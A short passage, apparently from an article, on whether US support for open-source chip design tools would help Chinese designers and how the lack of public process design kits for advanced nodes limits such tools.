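Chinese companies can download open-source tools too, and the developers of iEDA already use Yosys for synthesis. American support for such tools would therefore help Chinese designers at older nodes and give Chinese toolmakers some free code. Kleinhans seems willing to accept that because older-node chips aren't the ones he wants to stop. The American vendors may be less willing. In a blog post that Kleinhans quotes, a Cadence employee wrote that even a project limited to older chips might hurt the company by "draining off a lot of revenue".

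The plan depends on his 2022 judgement that open tools were highly unlikely to match commercial ones this decade, and that foundries were just as unlikely to publish process design kits for their newest processes. The judgement about tools looks less safe now that AI agents can improve open-source design software for a few thousand dollars. Foundries are still highly unlikely to publish the kits, and without them even excellent open tools can't produce a reliable 2 nm layout. This barrier is weaker at 7 nm, because a Chinese foundry can privately give its own kit to a team improving the open tools.
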